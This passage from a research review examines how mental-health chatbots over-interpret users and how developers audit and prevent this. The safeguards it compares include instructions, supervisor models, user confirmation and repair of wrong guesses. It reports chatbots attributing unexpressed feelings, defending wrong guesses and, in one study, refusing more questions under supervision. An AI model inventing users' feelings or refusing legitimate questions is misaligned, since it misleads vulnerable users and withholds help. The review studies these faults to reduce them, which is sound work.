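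Agreement was weaker on some judgements than the overall figures suggest. GPT-4o mini, the researchers' first choice, reached only 0.453 for fear, 0.465 for anxiety and 0.489 for depression, well below the agreement in their final ratings. An auditor therefore has to test the chosen model on the specific judgement it will make. The human raters were also students, not clinicians. The labels in Fong and colleagues' study did agree well with those of two psychologists, but the labels described explanations of another person's behaviour in invented stories.

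Agreement on empathy may also be the wrong test. The empathy scale in the transcript study measures how strongly a therapist communicates an understanding of the client's feelings. "You're terrified of losing your job" could get the top score on such a scale, although Leila has never mentioned her job being at risk. To detect over-interpretation, the rating model would need to find the user's words that support each of the chatbot's claims. It might still miss errors that it tends to make itself, such as reading "sick" as "anxious".

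A rating model can also overstate the error rate when errors are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Among 2,000 replies with a true error rate of 3.4%, it would catch 54 of the 68 errors and wrongly flag 97 sound replies. It would flag 151 replies in total, or about 7.5%, more than double the true rate, and almost two-thirds of those flags would be wrong.

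An auditor can correct for this by having clinicians check a random sample of the replies, both flagged and unflagged, to find out how often the model is right. The corrected rate is

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In this example, (7.55% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) gives 3.4%. If clinicians check only the flagged replies, they can remove the false alarms but will not find the 14 errors that the model missed. A small mistake in the false-alarm rate also has a large effect on the result. If the auditor used 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would fall to about 2.1%.

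### From errors to harm

Even an accurate error rate does not measure how many users are harmed. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) examined 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and concluded that nobody knows how often failures such as false information or excessive agreement occur in mental health conversations, or how they affect users. Of the 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested them on invented cases or benchmarks, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

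The review found only one survey on the question, which suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. But people can report only what they notice, and a user who accepts a feeling the chatbot invented would not report it. Diel and colleagues also point out that some people may ignore a bad reply.

An audit could also follow up the errors it finds by asking users about them. Soon after a session, researchers could show users some of the chatbot's replies, both those that raters marked as errors and those they didn't, and ask whether each was accurate and what they did next. Mixing the two would keep users from guessing which replies were marked, and asking about the unmarked ones would uncover misreadings that no rater could detect from the transcript.

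## Preventing and repairing the errors

A developer's first decision is how much of the conversation the language model should write. The more the model writes, the more it needs other safeguards, such as detailed instructions, a second model that checks each reply, or a way for the user to correct a mistake.

### Scripted questions, generated replies and both together

*Response Generation for Cognitive Behavioral Therapy with Large Language Models* (Izumi, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) compared scripted and generated replies in a single CBT exercise. Every version of the Japanese chatbot opened with the same seven prompts about the user's situation, mood and automatic thoughts, but the next six turns differed. One version asked scripted Socratic questions, such as what evidence there was against the thought and what outcome was most realistic. In another, GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a third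 added the scripted questions to GPT-4's replies. Two more used a much smaller model trained on counselling chats from Osaka.

The researchers recruited 105 people online and obtained 86 valid responses. Participants rated the intensity of their mood before and after the exercise, then judged the conversation.

| Source of the six turns | People | Average fall in mood intensity | Change in thinking (0–30) | Chatbot's empathy (0–10) |
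|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions | 24 | 28% | 16.6 | 5.42 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 44% | 19.8 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 and scripted questions | 18 | 49% | 18.8 | 7.44 |
| Smaller model | 14 | 22% | 14.4 | 6.93 |
| Smaller model and scripted questions | 13 | 19% | 16.9 | 6.85 |

GPT-4 did significantly better than the script on mood and empathy. The smaller model did not, although it had learned from real counsellors. Adding the scripted questions made no significant difference to either model. They were probably redundant for GPT-4, because it asked Socratic questions in every conversation, even when instructed not to.

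The groups were small, and the versions also differed in speed. Scripted replies arrived instantly, while GPT-4 took several seconds or more. The instant replies made one participant feel that the chatbot had not considered their message.

Nobody counted misreadings, but GPT-4 overstepped in a published example. A user troubled by acne said they checked the mirror and paid attention to their diet. GPT-4 replied that an earlier thought might not match reality and offered a replacement, "I have control over my skin condition." The user had not reached this conclusion, and it may not be true. Such a reply could still improve someone's mood, so the mood scores can't show whether GPT-4 guided people well.

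Izumi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts use a language model to prepare a large stock of replies, check them all in advance and let the chatbot choose among them. Users would then see only checked replies, but the chatbot could still choose the wrong one, as Tessa did when it answered "Haha" with "Wonderful!"

### Planning the question before writing it

*The Art of Socratic Inquiry* introduces the Socratic Inquiry Framework, which plans each reply before the model writes it. It targets chatbots that offer sympathy where a question would help. One classifier decides when to ask a question by choosing among ten strategies, such as questioning, reflecting a feeling or giving information. A second chooses the type of Socratic question. The model receives both choices along with the conversation. When Leila fears that her colleagues will see she is "not up to it", the framework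 might choose a question that asks for a definition, and the model could ask what being "up to it" would look like.

The developers scored how actively replies questioned the user's thinking. In conversations of several turns, the planner raised their own model's score from 0.56 to 0.97. It helped some models already trained for therapy much less. CBT-LLM's score, for example, rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The developers suspect that the planner's choices conflicted with what these models had learned.

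Each classifier alone produced most of the benefit, with scores of 0.94 and 0.95, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot needs both. The score also rewards asking questions whether or not the moment is right. In the counselling data that trained the planner, therapists asked questions in about 65% of their turns, so a planner with good timing should often choose a response other than a question. The tests used simulated dialogues, mainly in Chinese, so they could not show whether real users would tire of being questioned. For newer models that already ask too many questions, a planner that encourages asking could make the problem worse.

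### Instructions and a choice of moves

Instructions are easier to implement than a planner because they require no extra model or training. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set called LLM4CBT, written to stop GPT-4 from giving early advice and diagnoses. The instructions describe a therapist's role, explain automatic thoughts with examples, and tell the model to reflect and normalise "rather than providing a solution". They also explain the downward arrow technique, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true.

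The researchers gave GPT-4 the clients' messages from 366 real counselling conversations, with and without these instructions. They used GPT-4 to sort each reply into one of five categories, such as questions, reflections and solutions. With the instructions, the model's reply fell into the same category as the human therapist's in 43.38% of cases, compared with 16.21% without them.

This is a large improvement, but the measure is easy to satisfy. The therapists asked questions in 3,927 of their 7,669 replies, so a chatbot that always asked a question would have matched them 51% of the time. The models also saw only the client's latest message, so both versions were at a disadvantage whenever the meaning of that message depended on an earlier one.

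The simulated sessions are more informative about overstepping. One client described washing their hands 20 times each morning. The uninstructed model immediately named obsessive–compulsive disorder, while LLM4CBT asked about the thoughts that accompanied the washing. When another client did not feel ready to talk, LLM4CBT answered "Whenever you are ready" and stopped asking. These sessions lasted only four exchanges, so they don't show whether LLM4CBT would keep following its instructions through a full exercise.

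Baldo and colleagues found a more effective way to deliver instructions. They turned each of their ten types of reply, which they call moves, into a tool that the model had to select before writing anything. The tool then returned short directions for that move. For an interpretation, the directions are to be tentative, rely on what the person has shared, avoid diagnosis and explicitly invite correction.

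The researchers measured the effect by comparing how often models and clinicians made each move in the same human sessions. Across three models, the average gap fell from 7.83 percentage points to 4.18 with the tools. Putting the definitions of the moves in the model's general instructions reduced the gap only to 7.28. The tools may have worked better because they forced the model to choose and gave it directions just before it wrote its reply.

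The table gives the share of replies containing each of four of the moves. The clinicians' figures come from the human sessions, and the last two columns come from sessions the models led with simulated patients.

| Move | Clinicians | Human sessions, no tools | Human sessions, tools | Model-led, no tools | Model-led, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 27.4% | 64.4% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
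| Showing understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 49.4% |
| Interpreting | 3.4% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Discussing or repairing how the session is going | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The tools reduced the models' excessive questioning but did not make interpretations less frequent in the sessions the models led. In those sessions, models offered interpretations about four times as often as clinicians did in theirs. The count includes both careful and overconfident interpretations, so the tools may still have improved the wording. Baldo and colleagues also warn that using each type of move as often as clinicians do does not prove that a model is competent or safe.

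Their directions include a useful test for telling a reflection from an interpretation: "Could the person have said this about themselves?" Alone, this test is too generous, because Leila *could* have said that she was terrified of losing her job. The other directions are stricter, limiting reflections to what the person has explicitly expressed. A developer could simply have the model check whether Leila has made the statement, in the same or equivalent words.

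Training can build similar habits into the model itself. In an example from *TherapyGym* (2026), an untrained model reassured a user that "snapping doesn't mean you're out of control". The trained version suggested slowing down and asked what had happened when the user's project went off track. The example shows the intended change, from reassurance to finding out more, but not how often training achieves it.

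### Keeping a record of what the user said

A chatbot that stores its guesses as facts will base later replies on them. *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean counselling chatbot designed to keep guesses separate from facts. It maintains a record with six headings, including the current problem, what triggered it and how it affects daily life. For each entry, the system has to find supporting words in the user's message. If it finds none, it leaves the entry blank, and it marks any inference as an inference.

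Blank entries then help the chatbot choose its next question. If Leila has described feeling sick but not what set it off, the chatbot can ask about the trigger instead of inventing one. Before the chatbot sends its reply, another component checks that the question fits her latest message and does not repeat a recent one. This component can keep, replace or remove the question, or add one.

In a test, 27 participants found the full system more natural than a simpler baseline and were more willing to continue using it. A certified counsellor judged that it understood people's core issues much better. None of these measures counted unsupported statements, so they cannot show how well the record prevented them. The system also looks for cognitive distortions and infers users' beliefs and wishes, and it can misinterpret a user's words even when it quotes them. For example, "She hated my report"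 supports an entry about what Leila thinks, but not one about what her manager thinks.

### A second model as supervisor

CaiTI's developers only planned a component to check replies, but other researchers have compared the same model with and without supervision, using broader measures of quality.

*AutoCBT* (2025) describes a language model that acts as a counsellor and drafts an answer to a user's question. The counsellor then decides whether to consult up to five supervisors, which are also language models. Each supervisor is responsible for one part of a good CBT reply: empathy, identifying the key belief, challenging it, offering a strategy or encouraging the user. If the counsellor consults any of them, it uses their advice to revise its draft.

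The developers tested this on 100 Chinese and 100 English questions from counselling datasets. GPT-4o mini rated the answers on six qualities, with a maximum total of 42 points.

| Model and language | No CBT instructions | CBT instructions | CBT instructions and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Chinese | 32.3 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen, English | 33.7 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama, English | 34.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

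Instructions alone produced between three-quarters and four-fifths of the total improvement. When the developers scored the same system's answers before and after supervision, the supervised answers scored 1.2 points higher in Chinese and 0.8 higher in English. Stronger support for supervision came from psychology professionals, who chose the supervised answer as the best of the three for over 70% of the questions. But none of the versions revised its draft without advice, so revision alone might also have improved the answers.

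The supervisors also created new faults. The counsellor sometimes consulted the same supervisor repeatedly, so the developers limited it to one consultation per supervisor. It also sometimes tried to answer the user and ask for advice at the same time, which the developers treated as a decision to answer. Some supervisors wrote to the user instead of advising the counsellor. Making every supervisor begin with "Hello counsellor" reduced this error but did not eliminate it. With Llama, supervision at first raised the number of refused questions from three to eight out of 100, before further changes brought it down to two.

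*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used one supervisor, called a judge, which approves each reply or returns it with feedback. The study compared supervised and unsupervised conversations between GPT-4o mini and simulated clients. Supervision improved how well the chatbot collaborated with clients and raised its ratio of reflections to questions. Both effects were large by the usual standards, at 0.81 and 0.94 standard deviations.

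However, the judge uses a rating system from motivational interviewing that favours complex reflections. It could therefore approve a reply that invents a feeling, because the invention makes the reply seem more perceptive. In a check on 50 human counselling sessions, the judge's ratings generally agreed well with a clinician's, but the correlation was weakest, at 0.21, for the share of reflections that were complex.

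These comparisons show that supervision can improve a model's replies, but not that it reduces over-interpretation. Neither AutoCBT's six qualities nor the rating system behind PAIR-SAFE includes a count of the feelings or motives that a model attributes to users who never expressed them.

A more precise checker could look for specific faults. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a system in which a language model answers 16 factual questions about a reply, and fixed rules written with clinicians turn the answers into a verdict. The system reports which facts and rules led to the verdict. A developer could add the question "Does the reply name a feeling that the user has not named?" The rules would apply consistently, but the verdict would still depend on the model's answers being correct. The model might accept "anxious" as another way of saying "a bit sick".

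Like a rating model, a checker raises false alarms, and rewriting does not always remove an error. If a checker caught 27 of 34 faulty replies and half of those 27 still contained an error after rewriting, about 20 faulty replies would remain, plus any sound replies that the chatbot made faulty by rewriting them. Every user would also have to wait for the check, even when the reply needed no change.

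### Fixed limits and clinical review

In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) tested several safeguards together in a randomised trial of Woebot. For two weeks in late 2023, 81 adults used a version with replies from an early OpenAI model, and 79 used a scripted version. Both versions helped users challenge negative thoughts.

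The generative version did not give the model direct control of the conversation. One classifier stopped messages that suggested a risk of harm from reaching the model and offered those users helplines. Another redirected users who strayed from the topic. The model's instructions prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, and the software checked the format of each reply and searched it for banned words. If the model couldn't answer, it had to reply "Sorry, let's try again" and repeat its request.

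After the trial, two staff members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies and found no violations of the main rules. But one reply that passed clearly read too much into a user's message. The user had said only that they felt "hungover", and Woebot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". None of the rules prohibited unsupported assumptions, so a 100% success rate did not mean that Woebot had understood everyone.

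The trial had no group that used the generative version without its safeguards, so it cannot show which safeguards helped. Campellone and colleagues suggest testing each layer of safeguards separately. Woebot's maker funded the trial and employed most of the researchers.

Reviewing replies after the trial could not help the user with the hangover, but it gave the developers an error to fix. Two people who each spent one minute on every reply in the Woebot trial would have needed about 74 hours between them, even though its generative group had only 81 users. Clinicians can find errors faster if they start with the conversations most likely to contain them, such as those in which a user objected, gave several very short answers or stopped halfway through an exercise. They should also read some ordinary conversations, because people do not always notice or challenge a wrong guess.

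LLM4CBT's developers recommend closer supervision, with therapists checking replies and intervening when necessary. This could stop an error before it affects the user, but a chatbot that must wait for a therapist's approval loses one of its main advantages, being available at any hour.

### Asking the user to confirm

Woebot also asked users whether it had understood their problem. Users confirmed 286 of 292 descriptions of their problems (98%) in the generative version and 178 of 258 (69%) in the scripted one. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can understand people better than a script can, because the users themselves judged whether they had been understood.

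Asking users to confirm the chatbot's interpretation is still a weaker check than the figures suggest. In the researchers' own example of a success, a user said the day had been stressful and, when asked how they felt, answered "I'm depressed". Woebot replied that the stress had left the user "feeling down" and asked, "Is that right?" The user answered "pretty much". Woebot had softened "depressed" to "feeling down" and assumed that the stress had caused the feeling. That assumption was plausible, but "pretty much" may mean the user had noticed a difference and did not think it worth correcting.

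Politeness alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 29 percentage points, because users of the scripted version could also have agreed out of politeness. But users may accept a fluent summary more easily than a clumsy one, even when both are slightly wrong. The trial was too small to establish firmly that the versions differed, and overall satisfaction was similar in both.

Developers can make it easier for users to disagree. A question ending in "right?" invites a yes, whereas "What would you change about that?" suggests that corrections are normal. The second question also fits Young and Beck's advice to let patients adjust the therapist's summary. A summary should also separate its claims. If Woebot had said, "You've had a stressful day and you're feeling depressed. Are those connected?", the user could have confirmed both facts and rejected the link.

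Users would soon tire of being asked for confirmation after every reply, so the chatbot should ask mainly when the next step depends on the answer. In a thought record, for example, it should check that it has identified the right automatic thought before asking for evidence, because working with the wrong thought could waste the rest of the exercise.

### Withdrawing a wrong guess

Even with these safeguards, some misreadings will reach the user. Suppose Leila tells the chatbot that her manager moved their meeting from Monday to Friday, and adds, "so I just sat there". The chatbot replies, "You felt rejected when she moved it." Leila answers, "no, not rejected. I'd been up half the night getting ready for it."

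A good next turn would be, "I got that wrong. You'd been up half the night preparing. What was it like to hear that the meeting had moved?" The chatbot admits the mistake, repeats what Leila actually said and lets her name the feeling. She might answer, "relieved, to be honest. then annoyed that I'd bothered", which the chatbot probably wouldn't have guessed.

The following replies would make the misunderstanding worse or leave it in place.

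| Possible reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| "People often feel rejected without realising it." | It defends the guess and treats her objection as a lack of insight |
| "Sorry, you must have been furious about losing all that sleep." | It replaces one invented feeling with another |
| "I'm so sorry. I can see that I've hurt you." | It guesses how she feels about the mistake and shifts attention to the chatbot |
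| "Thanks for clarifying! What is the evidence that she rejected you?" | It thanks her for the correction and then ignores it |

Baldo and colleagues similarly told their models to repair errors by naming the problem briefly, taking responsibility, asking a clarifying question if necessary and changing course. One of their sample lines is "I may have missed you just now." That wording fits when a misunderstanding is only possible, but "may" is too weak once Leila has said no, because her answer confirms the mistake. Their patients were simulated, so the study could not show whether a repair makes real people feel better understood.

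After a wrong guess, a chatbot needs to correct any information it will use later, as well as its next sentence. The conversation still contains the word "rejected", and Laban and Hayashi found that language models often keep relying on their earlier attempts. A chatbot that keeps a separate record should therefore note that it suggested rejection and that Leila denied it. Deleting the guess without recording her denial could lead the model to make the same guess again.

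If Leila later changes her mind and writes, "maybe I did feel a bit rejected", the chatbot should accept this as new information and ask what made her think so, without claiming that its first guess was right. If she has to correct a second guess soon after the first, the chatbot should stop interpreting for a while and ask her to describe what happened in her own words.
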